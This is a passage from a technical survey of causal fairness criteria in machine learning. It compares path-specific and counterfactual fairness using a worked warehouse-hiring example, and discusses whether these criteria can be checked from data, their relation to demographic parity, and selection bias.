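In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2019) corrects the person's mediators. On this definition, a decision is fair to an individual if it matches the one they would have received with the protected attribute changed along the unfair paths. The procedure is the usual three-step computation, except that the action step sets A to the baseline along the unfair paths only. Maria gets the four years of unbroken work she would have had as a man, and the two-point deduction disappears. Her test result stays at 6, so her corrected score is 6 + 4 = 10.

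In a linear model this equals the ordinary prediction minus the path-specific effect, 6 − (−4).

Chiappa objects that Nabi and Shpitser's averaging discards information about the individual. Suppose their method reaches zero by removing sex from the equations for Y and B and leaving the other coefficients unchanged. The prediction is then F + 3, with the men's average replacing everyone's work history. Maria and a woman with the same test result but no unbroken work both get 9, whereas Chiappa's correction gives Maria 10 and the other woman 8. On income data, Chiappa attributes most of the constrained method's loss of accuracy to the averaging rather than to the fairness constraint.

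The objection does not apply to the 2024 method, which uses the full record. But that method corrects too much or too little for individual women, and Chiappa's method avoids this only by relying on the structural equations. If the equation for B is wrong, the recovered U_B will depend on sex, and the correction will leave some unfairness in place. Chiappa therefore adds latent variables to the model and trains a neural network with a penalty for any difference between the latent variables' distributions in men and women. A penalty that is too strong also erases useful information.

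Chiappa and Gillam (2018) altered the Berkeley data to favor men and penalize women directly in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, an earlier version of the work. A predictor that used gender matched 71.6% of the altered decisions, and one that used only the department matched 67.9%. The corrected predictor matched 67.1%, so it lost little accuracy beyond what came from reproducing the discrimination. Because the alteration affected both sexes, neither could serve as the baseline, so Chiappa and Gillam averaged over the two.

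Loftus and colleagues raise a different objection, that neither subtracting an effect from a prediction nor fitting a constrained model of Y obviously gives the most accurate fair rule. Their version lets the designer minimize any loss directly over the permitted inputs. The 2024 closed-form solution resolves this objection for average effects.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) consider it tedious to judge every path separately, so in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* they label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as the fitness test. A proxy is a variable that A influences but that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name.

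The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" reflect opposite presumptions. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from A to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, while under the benevolent viewpoint a path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The benevolent viewpoint is attractive in practice because it is easy to change the name on a résumé but hard to say what it would mean to intervene on someone's race. A rule R shows no proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P = p)) is the same for every value p of the proxy.

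Suppose a recruiter's rating X depends on the applicant's name P, so that X = α_X·A + βP + N_X, where N_X is noise, and the rule is R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X. Intervening on the name and substituting gives

R = (λ_P + λ_Xβ)p + λ_X(α_X·A + N_X).

The name's influence cancels when λ_P = −λ_Xβ, which makes the rule λ_X(X − βP). The program needs the name as an input to subtract its influence on the rating. Any influence of A on the rating that does not pass through the name remains.

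To handle a resolving variable, the analyst intervenes on it and cancels A's remaining influence. With the test held fixed, sex still lowers F + B by two points through the work history, so the fair rule is F + B + 2A, and Maria gets 10, as she does with Chiappa's correction. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that this cancellation generally requires access to the protected attribute. A designer without that access can remove the unresolved influence only by also removing some of the resolved influence.

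The choice of label matters a great deal for the career gap. If the firm treats work history as an ordinary unresolved variable, F + B + 2A still rewards Maria for a steadier career than most women's. If it labels work history a proxy, the rule must not respond to it at all, so that information is lost. Chiappa raises this loss as a general objection to the proxy criterion. Loftus and colleagues add that a constraint on interventional distributions applies only to groups, so the rule that reverses every individual's decision when A changes would pass.

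### Disparities without a causal path

All of these criteria follow arrows forward from the protected attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, argue that this misses some of the cases courts see. In their example, a company hires only applicants with higher education, and education reduces religious participation, so the company hires believers less often than non-believers. A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness finds that religion has no total, direct or indirect effect on hiring. The whole disparity comes from education, a common cause of religious belief and hiring.

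Zhang and Bareinboim therefore split the observed difference between groups into three parts. The direct part runs along the arrow from the attribute to the decision, the indirect part runs through mediators, and the spurious part runs through common causes. They define each part for people who actually have a given value of the attribute. The direct part, for instance, is the natural direct effect among people with A = a:

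DE = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = y | A = a) − P(Ŷ(0) = y | A = a).

Splitting a disparity into direct and indirect effects shows where it comes from but does not distinguish between the mediators, so the fitness test and the career gap would both count as indirect discrimination.

A common cause can also hide discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser construct a case in which the protected attribute is a past conviction. Men are far more likely than women to have a conviction, and also more likely to be hired. The hiring rates are similar, about 6% with a conviction and 5% without. If convictions had been assigned at random, the rates would have been 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

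Loftus and colleagues would not call the spurious part unfair. They would add a suspect common cause to the list of protected attributes, as with the mother's race. Under this approach, the company in the hiring case did not discriminate by religion unless education itself deserves protection.

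## When do the two criteria agree, and when do they disagree?

Counterfactual fairness covers every causal path from sex to the score and compares each applicant's score with the score that applicant would have had if their sex had been different. Nabi and Shpitser's criterion covers only the disallowed paths and averages the effect over the population. The choice of paths is separate from the choice between individual and average effects, so an analyst could also average the effect along all paths over the population, or measure the effect on each applicant along only the disallowed paths.

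### One definition with two settings

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, made these choices the two settings of a single definition. The analyst picks a set of causal paths, π, and a set of facts, O = o, that describes the people concerned. The definition requires

P(Ŷ(a₁ along π, a₀ elsewhere) = y | o) − P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | o) = 0.

Here a₀ is the baseline value of A and a₁ is its changed value, so the left side is the effect along π among people who fit the description o. An analyst can also accept an effect within some tolerance, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1 in their experiments.

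| Facts in the description | All causal paths | Disallowed paths only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero total effect | Zero path-specific effect (Nabi and Shpitser) |
| Sex | Zero total effect within each sex | Zero path-specific effect within each sex |
| Sex and the rest of the record | Counterfactual fairness | Path-specific fairness for individuals |

Counterfactual fairness is therefore a special case of the path-specific criterion. If π contains every path, no path carries the baseline value, and the nested counterfactual reduces to Ŷ(a₁). If the description is also the full record and the baseline is the person's actual sex, the requirement becomes counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it.

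*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result for yes-or-no decisions. Its definition compares average decisions, which is enough when there are only two outcomes. For a score with many values, equal averages are a weaker requirement than equal distributions, so the reduction holds only if the probabilities match for every y.

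They also use each person's actual group as the baseline. If the new value is "woman", nothing changes for the women in the population, so the condition depends only on the men. Even with no facts in the description, their version belongs in the middle row of the table, not the top one.

Kusner and colleagues, Loftus and colleagues, and Chiappa had all proposed path-specific criteria for individuals, so Wu and colleagues go too far when they present part of the bottom-right cell, discrimination against a particular individual along indirect paths, as unstudied. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) describes Chiappa's criterion as requiring the average unfair effect to be zero among people with identical features, and objects that this average cannot always be estimated.

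Within a column, a rule that passes in the bottom row also passes in the rows above, because the population effect is a weighted average of the effects for each record. A rule that passes in one column may pass or fail in the other.

### Four scoring rules

In the warehouse model, sex has the same effect on every applicant's score under any rule that adds up weighted inputs, so only the choice of paths matters, not the choice between individuals and averages. As before, the fitness test is allowed, while the career gap and the direct use of sex are disallowed. The effects below are of changing sex from man to woman. The last three columns show Maria's actual score, her score if her sex were changed along all paths, and her score if it were changed along only the disallowed paths.

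| Rule | Total effect | Disallowed effect | Passes | Maria's score | All paths changed | Disallowed paths changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F + B | −3 | −2 | Neither | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| F + B + 2A | −1 | 0 | Path-specific only | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| F + B + 3A | 0 | +1 | Counterfactual fairness only | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| B + 2A | 0 | 0 | Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Women lose three points under F + B, two because of their work histories and one because of the test. The firm considers the loss on the test legitimate. A two-point bonus makes up for the work histories only, and a third point makes up for the test as well. Counterfactual fairness requires that third point, whereas the path-specific criterion treats it as discrimination in favor of women.

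With weights w_F, w_B and w_A on the three inputs, the total effect is −w_F − 2w_B + w_A and the disallowed effect is −2w_B + w_A. They differ by −w_F, the effect along the allowed path, so both can be zero only if w_F is zero. A firm that wants a linear rule to satisfy both criteria therefore has to ignore the fitness test, even though the firm meant to allow the effect of sex through that test. If sex had no effect on test results, a bonus of 2w_B would satisfy both criteria whatever the weight on the test.

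The path-specific criterion also puts no limit on the size of the allowed effect. The rule 10F + B + 2A passes, although it lowers women's scores by ten points on average. Someone still has to judge whether the job justifies so much weight on fitness.

The result depends on the labels. For an accounting firm that also disallows the test, F + B + 3A passes the path-specific criterion and F + B + 2A fails. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts the complete invariance of counterfactual fairness with a path-specific approach that lets institutions decide which paths are admissible. In the warehouse case, the firm makes that decision and has an interest in the answer.

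Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college that might label the paths the other way around, allowing the direct use of race for affirmative action but disallowing the influence of race through culturally biased tests. If the warehouse allowed the direct path and disallowed the other two, F + B + 3A would have a disallowed effect of −3. No bonus could remove this effect, because a bonus acts along the direct path, which would then be allowed.

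*Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) also objects that counterfactual fairness fails to separate wrongful from permissible discrimination, but it proposes a criterion that does not require sorting paths. Under this criterion, a prediction is wrongful when the protected attribute influences it more than the attribute's causal relevance to the outcome warrants. Suppose job performance equals the test result plus noise, so being a woman lowers it by one point. The predictor F + B is wrongful because it lowers women's scores by three points, whereas F + B + 2A is not wrongful because it lowers them by only one, matching the difference in performance.

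This remedy works only if the outcome itself is free of discrimination. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, prejudiced employers turn down qualified applicants, who are then more likely to default on loans. The protected attribute does affect default, so the remedy would allow a lender to pass on the employers' prejudice, which counterfactual fairness would not allow.

### Paths that offset each other

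Under both criteria, a gain along one path can offset a loss along another, as the bonuses in F + B + 2A and F + B + 3A do. The criteria differ only in which losses a bonus may offset.

Plečko and Bareinboim also define structural criteria, which depend on whether a path exists, not on whether its effect is zero. A rule fails the structural direct criterion if the protected attribute is one of its inputs, and the structural indirect criterion if any input is a variable that the attribute affects. F + B fails only the indirect criterion. The other three rules fail both, including B + 2A, which still passes counterfactual fairness and the firm's path-specific test.

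When effects along different paths offset each other, a rule can be counterfactually fair even though few people would call it fair. Suppose the program accepts women with interrupted careers and men with unbroken ones, and rejects everyone else. Nine in ten women have interrupted careers, nine in ten men have unbroken ones, and anyone who fits this pattern as a woman would also have fit it as a man. Changing an applicant's sex along every path also changes the career, so the decision stays the same and the rule is counterfactually fair.

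If only the sex that the program receives changes from man to woman, and the men's careers stay as they were, nine in ten men go from acceptance to rejection and one in ten goes from rejection to acceptance, so the direct effect is −0.8. Changing only the careers also gives −0.8, but the total effect is zero.

The program rejects a woman with an unbroken career and accepts a man with the identical record. Counterfactual fairness does not detect this because it compares her with the man she would have been, who would have had an interrupted career and also been rejected. The path-specific criterion detects it only if the analyst tests the direct path separately. If the firm disallows both paths and tests them together, the effect is again zero.

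Zhang and Bareinboim report a simulation with a similar pattern. The direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect about −0.80, but the total effect was −0.006 and the observed gap between the groups was 0.009. An auditor who looked only at the gap or the total effect would have found almost nothing.

### Effects that average out across people

Effects can also cancel between people. Under Loftus and colleagues' reversing rule, changing A flips every individual's decision but leaves the average unchanged. They used the rule to criticize Kilbertus and colleagues' requirement that the protected attribute have no total effect on average. The rule has no mediators, so the direct path is the only one, and its average path-specific effect is also zero. The rule therefore passes in both columns of the top row of the grid. If the record includes the hidden trait that determines which way each decision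 flips, the rule fails in both columns of the bottom row, because the effect is +1 for people who have the trait and −1 for everyone else.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a less extreme example. A startup bases its hiring on gender, age and education. Among younger applicants, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to be hired, and among older applicants, women are 20 points more likely than men. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of gender is zero.

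In their model, the women in the pool tend to be younger than the men, with about 59% of women in the younger group. Treating the women as men would therefore raise their average chance of being hired by about 3.5 points, while treating only the young women as men would raise theirs by 20 points. The measured discrimination goes from 0 to 3.5 to 20 points as the description becomes more specific, even though the rule and the path stay the same.

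Wu and colleagues generated data from a known model and computed total effects of 0.34, −0.06, 0.23 and 0.08 for four kinds of record. With a tolerance of 0.1, the rule was unfair to people with the first and third kinds of record and fair to people with the other two.

Path-specific methods that constrain an average have the same problem. Nabi and Benkeser's method, for example, corrects too much for some women and too little for others.

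Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not be satisfied with guarantees about averages. In their view, anyone who defends an average by saying that it hides no offsetting effects in a particular case is already making a claim about what would have happened to individuals, and such claims are better made openly.

Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that averages also have an advantage. They don't require any assumption about how one person's two potential outcomes are related, and nobody ever observes both. In the startup case, an analyst doesn't have to choose between these positions. Because gender does not affect age, the analyst can compute the average direct effect separately for younger and older applicants, without reconstructing any individual's counterfactual record. This is harder in the warehouse case, where sex affects both the test result and the work history.

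### Common causes

In Zhang and Bareinboim's religion case, where the company hires only on education, the two criteria agree. Religion has no causal path to the decision, so the rule passes both. Zhang and Bareinboim nevertheless count the resulting disparity as spurious discrimination, which they measure as

SE = P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

Here A = 1 means a person is a believer. The left term is the share of believers the company would have hired had they been non-believers, and the right term is the share of actual non-believers it hired. Religion is 0 in both terms, so any difference between them must come from other ways the two groups differ. The company looks only at education, which a change of religion would not affect, so SE equals the gap in education. In a simulation with 5,000 records, the company hired every non-believer and no believers, and the spurious effect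 accounted for the whole gap.

It is less clear that this gap is discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim stipulate that education is a legitimate hiring criterion, and the company defends itself by arguing that education explains the disparity. A large spurious effect supports that defense. Plečko and Bareinboim are stricter and call a decision totally fair only if it has no direct, indirect or spurious connection to the protected attribute. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still presents the three effects alongside counterfactual fairness, as a more detailed account of where a disparity comes from.

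Loftus and colleagues would tell anyone who finds the company's rule unfair to add education to the protected attributes. The rule would then fail counterfactual fairness, because changing an applicant's education changes the decision. But the company could no longer use education at all, even as a job qualification.

Kusner and colleagues take the opposite approach to the Berkeley admissions, suggesting that gender need not count as a protected attribute if it affects admission only through the applicant's free choice of department. Changing the list of protected attributes can settle cases in which the paths from an attribute are all allowed or all forbidden. It can't represent the warehouse's position that sex may influence the score through fitness but not through a career gap.

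Whether an association counts as spurious also depends on how the analyst draws the graph. Zhang and Bareinboim give redlining, or denying services to certain neighborhoods, as an example of an association that runs through common causes. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, segregated housing makes race a cause of where people live. A rule that penalizes certain neighborhoods fails counterfactual fairness if the graph has an arrow from race to neighborhood. If the graph instead has a common cause behind both, with no arrow between them, the same rule passes unless that common cause is itself protected.

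## Can counterfactual fairness be checked from data?

An auditor can use data to show that a decision rule is not counterfactually fair, but hardly ever to show that it is. The difficulty remains even under better conditions than any auditor will have. Suppose a coin flip sets each applicant's protected attribute A, so A shares no causes with any other variable. A affects one mediator, M, which equals 1 for 60% of applicants with A = 0 and 40% of applicants with A = 1. The rule approves an applicant when M = 1. The errors are independent, and the sample is as large as the auditor wants.

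Changing everyone from A = 0 to A = 1 lowers the approval rate from 0.6 to 0.4, so the average effect of A is −0.2. An approved applicant with A = 0 has M(0) = 1, but we don't know their M(1). The probability that they would also have been approved with A = 1 depends on q, the share of people for whom M(0) and M(1) are both 1. Given q, the two approval rates determine the rest of the table.

| | M(1) = 1 | M(1) = 0 | Total |
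|---|---|---|---|
| M(0) = 1 | q | 0.6 − q | 0.6 |
| M(0) = 0 | 0.4 − q | q | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.4. The approved applicant's chance of approval under A = 1 is q/0.6, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. For a rejected applicant with A = 1, the chance of approval under A = 0 is between 1/3 and 1. The share of applicants whose decision depends on A is 1 − 2q, which can be anything from 20% to 100%.

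Assuming independent errors does not help determine q, because q depends on how one person's M(0) and M(1) are related, and the assumption does not specify that relation.

### Assumptions that pick an answer

Analysts usually get a single number by assuming more about the equation for M. They may assume monotonicity, meaning that changing A from 0 to 1 never changes anyone's M from 0 to 1. The lower left cell of the table is then zero, q is 0.4, and the approved applicant's chance is 2/3. If they instead assume that M(0) and M(1) are independent, q is 0.24 and the chance is 0.4.

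A structural equation with one shared error term can impose monotonicity even if no one states it as an assumption. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let M = 1 when U < 0.6 − 0.2A. Everyone with U below 0.4 gets M = 1 whether A is 0 or 1, so q is again 0.4. This result depends on the form of the equation as well as the shared error. If M = 1 when U < 0.6 for A = 0, and when U > 0.6 for A = 1, the approval rates are still 0.6 and 0.4, but q is zero and changing A reverses every decision.

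Additive errors have the same effect on continuous variables. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, considers a randomized trial of a drug. Health at each dose follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and had a health score of 5. If the error is simply added to the mean, she would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If the error changes sign above dose 5, her score at dose 6 would have been above the mean, at 12.6. In a third model, the errors at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.61, and her counterfactual score follows a distribution centered on 8.0.

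All three models fit the trial equally well. De Lara points out that an additive error always preserves ranks, so a patient at the tenth percentile under one dose stays at the tenth percentile under every other. Changing the model's coefficients changes the averages, but each patient still keeps the same rank across doses. In the approval example, a model that adds an error to a hidden score and sets M = 1 above some cutoff also preserves ranks, and it gives the answer 2/3.

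No experiment can test the choice, because a trial assigns each person one value of A and so shows either M(0) or M(1), never both. A larger trial measures the rates of 0.6 and 0.4 more precisely, but every value of q from 0 to 0.4 is compatible with them. Recording more variables can narrow that range, but usually not to a single value.

The statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual claims of this kind "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to do without them. Silva thinks the critique is worth keeping in mind, but adds that even Dawid accepts some uses for counterfactual models. De Lara proposes making the relation between potential outcomes an explicit choice. The analyst first fits the part of the model that experiments can test, then states separately how the outcomes under different values of A are coupled. This lets critics see the choice, though it does not make the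 choice easier to justify.

### What a gap between groups can refute

In the approval example, the data are enough to show that the rule is not counterfactually fair under any value of q. Even at q = 0.4, one applicant in five would have received a different decision.

If both approval rates are 0.5, the average effect is zero and q can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. When q is 0.5, A makes no difference to anyone and the rule is counterfactually fair. When q is 0, A flips every decision, as in the reversing rule that Loftus and colleagues imagined. The auditor sees the same records in both cases.

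Equal approval rates are an instance of demographic parity, the requirement that decisions have the same distribution in every protected group. Counterfactual fairness implies parity if A is independent of the potential outcomes, a condition called ignorability, which a coin flip guarantees. The proof takes four steps:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a), by consistency

= P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a), by counterfactual fairness, averaged over records

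= P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a'), by ignorability

= P(Ŷ = y | A = a'), by consistency.

The third step fails without ignorability. For instance, the company that hired based only on education was counterfactually fair with respect to religion but still hired believers less often.

Where ignorability is plausible, a gap between groups is evidence against counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for the 1973 admissions even if a hidden common cause affects both the choice of department and the admissions decision, provided that sex shares no hidden cause with either. Berkeley admitted a larger share of male applicants than of female applicants, so its decisions were not counterfactually fair. This does not establish whether any department treated men and women differently, because counterfactual fairness also counts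 the effect of sex on where people applied.

For that narrower question, Bhadane and colleagues require that changing an applicant's sex, with the department held fixed, never changes the decision. They derive a test from this requirement. If sex has no direct influence, an applicant's background determines whether a given department would admit them, so the same background cannot lead to both admission and rejection there. The share of men who apply there and are admitted, plus the share of women who apply there and are rejected, therefore cannot exceed one. The same is true with the sexes swapped.

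The data for the six largest departments pass this test comfortably, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from them. But the test is weak, because a department can fail only if the share of men who apply to it and the share of women who apply to it add up to more than one. This is unlikely when applicants are spread across six departments.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

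Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. Their theorem states that a trivial modification turns any predictor that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. The proof relabels the predictor's output as the background variable U and then uses U as the prediction. Parity makes U independent of A, as a background variable should be. Changing A does not alter background variables, so it does not alter the prediction.

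When both approval rates are 0.5, the relabeling amounts to declaring that M is a background variable and therefore that q is 0.5, although the data don't determine q. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a rule with parity may not be counterfactually fair once the causal model is fixed, and say they consider a setting in which they can build a causal model of their choice. In that setting, the theorem means that for any rule with parity, some causal model that fits the data makes the rule counterfactually fair.

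A rule that is counterfactually fair under one causal model will usually be unfair under some other model that fits the same data. The warehouse rule F + B + 3A gives Maria 11 points, and in the original model she would also have scored 11 as a man. Under the altered fitness equation, in which people who do well as women would have done badly as men, she would have scored 7. The rule satisfies parity under both equations, and no data on F could distinguish the two equations.

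Silva gives the general counterexample. A coin flip sets A, and a feature X has potential outcomes X(0) and X(1) that are jointly normal, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The predictor measures how far a person stands from the average of their own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

It has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Consider someone with A = 0 whose score is z. Given X(0), the other potential outcome X(1) is normal with mean μ₁ + ρσ₁z and variance σ₁²(1 − ρ²). Standardizing it gives the counterfactual score:

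Ŷ(1) is normal with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ².

Counterfactual fairness requires Ŷ(1) to equal z with certainty, which happens for everyone only if ρ = 1. For a person two standard deviations above their group's average, the possibilities look like this:

| ρ | Mean of the counterfactual score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 |

The data determine both means and both standard deviations but not ρ, just as they did not determine q. Under the familiar equation X = A + U, ρ must equal 1 because both potential outcomes contain the same U, and any linear rule in A and X that satisfies parity is then also counterfactually fair. Silva describes this as a much less interesting result that relies on strong causal assumptions. His claim that an adversary could find an unfair world for any predictor with parity is slightly too strong,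 since a constant score is fair in every world, but the counterexample works for rules that depend on something A affects.

So neither criterion implies the other in general. Counterfactual fairness implies parity under ignorability, but the converse also requires an assumption about how each person's potential outcomes are related. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) nevertheless repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result and on that basis faults counterfactual fairness for the same shortcomings as parity.

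### The law school experiments

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six algorithms that predict law students' first-year grades. Three follow the levels of assumption in Kusner and colleagues' paper. Two simple benchmarks convert each student's position within their own group to the same position in the whole population, one by assuming normal distributions and the other by matching quantiles. The last is an ordinary linear regression on all the variables, including race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter used a Kruskal–Wallis test to check whether predictions had the same median in four groups defined by race and sex. A small p-value is evidence that the medians differ.

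| Algorithm | p-value for equal medians | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Benchmark with normal distributions | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Benchmark with quantiles | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Ordinary regression | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |

Level 2 was the only causal method that achieved parity, and the benchmarks achieved it with less error. This is a reason to use the benchmarks if the goal is parity. But the experiment could not observe the grade each student would have received as a member of another group, so the result is no evidence that the benchmarks give students that grade.

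The other two levels failed for different reasons. "Level 1" here only dropped race and sex from the inputs. Silva objects that the original Level 1 permits only variables that the protected attributes do not affect. At Level 3, the background variables inferred from the records differed between groups, which violated the fitted causal model's independence assumption.

For 40 randomly chosen Black men, the benchmarks kept the order of the ordinary regression's predictions, while the three levels shuffled it. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that Level 2 and the benchmarks could meet the same definitions and disagree so much about individuals. This is possible because parity constrains only the distribution of scores in each group, and many orderings of the same people produce the same distribution. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within groups,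 partly because people will find it easier to trust. But this also preserves any unfairness in how the original scores rank people within a group.

### Causal settings that restore an equivalence

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, accept that whether counterfactual fairness can be checked from data depends on the causal model, and ask which group fairness criterion corresponds to it under each model. In one of their cases, police bias makes race affect whether a crime is reported and prosecuted, but not whether the person commits it. In that case, a predictor of recidivism is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity.

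In two other cases, the data contain only selected people. If selection depends on race and the outcome, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds, meaning that people with the same outcome receive each prediction at the same rate in every group. If selection depends on race and the predictors, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, meaning that people with the same prediction have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group.

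These results depend on three assumptions. First, A has no common causes with the other variables. Second, once A is known, everything in the record that helps predict the outcome lies in the part that A does not affect. Third, the distribution is faithful to the graph, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because effects happen to cancel.

Inferring counterfactual fairness from the group criterion relies on faithfulness. This assumption rules out Silva's standardized predictor and cases where two groups have equal approval rates but individual decisions would change if the person's group changed. People usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, which is reasonable for a predictor designed without parity in mind. But Anthis and Veitch suggest enforcing the matching group criterion to achieve counterfactual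 fairness, and training a predictor to satisfy parity can produce this cancellation by design.

Their experiment, on income records with a simulated protected attribute, supports the other direction, from counterfactual fairness to the group criterion. A counterfactually fair predictor had a parity gap of −0.0005 in the first setting, an equalized-odds gap of −0.0021 in the second and a calibration gap of 0.0040 in the third. The gaps on the criteria that did not match the setting ranged from 0.08 to 0.82 in absolute value. The experiment did not test whether a predictor that met the group criterion was counterfactually fair.

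Generali Lince and colleagues use a counterfactual that keeps a student's ability but redraws the chance disturbances. Fresh draws are independent by definition, so the troublesome correlation disappears and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity among people of equal ability. An auditor could test for this parity if ability were known. If the analyst held nothing about the person fixed, the condition would become demographic parity.

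The conditional and overall versions can differ greatly. In one simulation, high ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. Overall parity matches high values of the feature in one group with high values in the other, but fairness at equal ability requires matching high values with low ones. A method designed for overall parity achieved it but left a quarter of the original model's unfairness among people of equal ability. The method of Generali Lince and colleagues removed both kinds of unfairness but had a larger prediction error.

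However, the records don't include ability, so the analyst has to infer it from a causal model. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that if the inferred ability still depends on group membership, scores that pass the test may still be biased. This approach therefore replaces an untestable assumption about the relation between potential outcomes with one about how ability is defined and measured.

### Selection into the data

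The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity relies on ignorability. For sex, that assumption is plausible in a whole population but much less so in a dataset of job applicants.

Suppose fitness results in the population follow F = 5 − A + U_F, where U_F is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Men then get 6 or 4, and women get 5 or 3. People apply only if they would score at least 4, so all the men apply, but only the women with U_F = 1 do, and they score 5. Each of these women would have scored 6 as a man, but male and female applicants both average 5, so sex appears to have no effect on the average.

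Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, prove that a model with independent errors and a protected attribute that shares no causes with other variables can give the right counterfactuals for selected data only if ignorability holds among the selected people. Ignorability doesn't hold here, so any such model gives the wrong counterfactuals. It must give the women's results "as men" the same distribution as the actual men's results, half 6 and half 4.

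The rule F + A is counterfactually fair in the true model, but it also violates parity among the applicants, giving every woman 6 and the men an average of 5. An analyst who fits a model with independent errors to these applicants, and builds a rule that is fair according to that model, will get parity in this data. According to Fawkes and colleagues, such a procedure guarantees only parity, and nothing causal, when ignorability fails.

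They found a case in which the data rule out ignorability. The Adult dataset, a popular benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census, is 33% female, so women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. For ignorability to hold among the people in the dataset, a woman with any given record would have to be about 2.1 times as likely to be included if she were a man. But the compilers included everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met the rules was already certain to be included, so being a man could not have made her more likely to be included.

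The same check needs a much higher inclusion rate to pass on the law school data. Some group of women with the same record would have to apply with a probability above 0.789, based on the figures in the paper's appendix (the main table gives 0.753). Passing the check would prove little anyway. Fawkes and colleagues instead argue that grades and test scores influence who applies, so ignorability among applicants would require an exact balance that nobody has reason to expect. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone had they been born female, so they would have had no grades to compare.

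Fawkes and colleagues consider two other things that the counterfactuals from such a model could describe. They might describe people who would have applied whatever their sex, but nobody can identify these people from the data. Or they might describe a change of sex at the moment of application, in which case the analyst should change only the entry for sex and leave the applicant's earlier grades as they are.

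### Ancestral closure and the disability example

A list of protected attributes is ancestrally closed if it includes every cause of its members. Fawkes and colleagues, like Plečko and Bareinboim, believe that counterfactual fairness requires an ancestrally closed list. Fawkes and colleagues also use the term more broadly, to rule out hidden causes that a protected attribute shares with other variables. Silva replies to both groups that the definition of counterfactual fairness contains no such requirement.

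That settles what the definition requires, but does not make it easier to check. If A shares causes with the other variables, the groups differ for reasons besides A, and comparing them no longer gives even the average counterfactual. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis for this reason, since a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's education, wealth and neighborhood. Adding the parents' race to the list does not remove the problem, because the parents' race was correlated with the same factors when they were born.

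Their most pointed example is a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. An applicant who still earns competitive grades is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. But a model with independent errors, fitted to applicants, makes the disabled applicants as a group look like average applicants without the disability, so a rule that is fair according to this model would not account for what they had overcome.

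Silva answers that counterfactual fairness can recognize such a candidate. Suppose the predictor increases with both the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it, and that the disability never raises anyone's score. Suppose also that two candidates have the same actual score x, but only the first is disabled. The first would have scored at least x without the disability, and the second would have scored at most x with it. The first candidate's prediction is therefore at least as high as the second's.

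The argument is correct, but it assumes that the model has the right counterfactuals, which Fawkes and colleagues doubt. In the fitness example, the corresponding assumption is that being a woman never raises anyone's result. A model with independent errors cannot satisfy this assumption on the applicants' data, because it implies that half of the women who scored 5 would have scored 4 as men. With test results for the whole population, including the women who never applied, the assumption would be compatible with independent errors, and the two together would give the correct answer of 6.

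## Can path-specific effects be computed from data?

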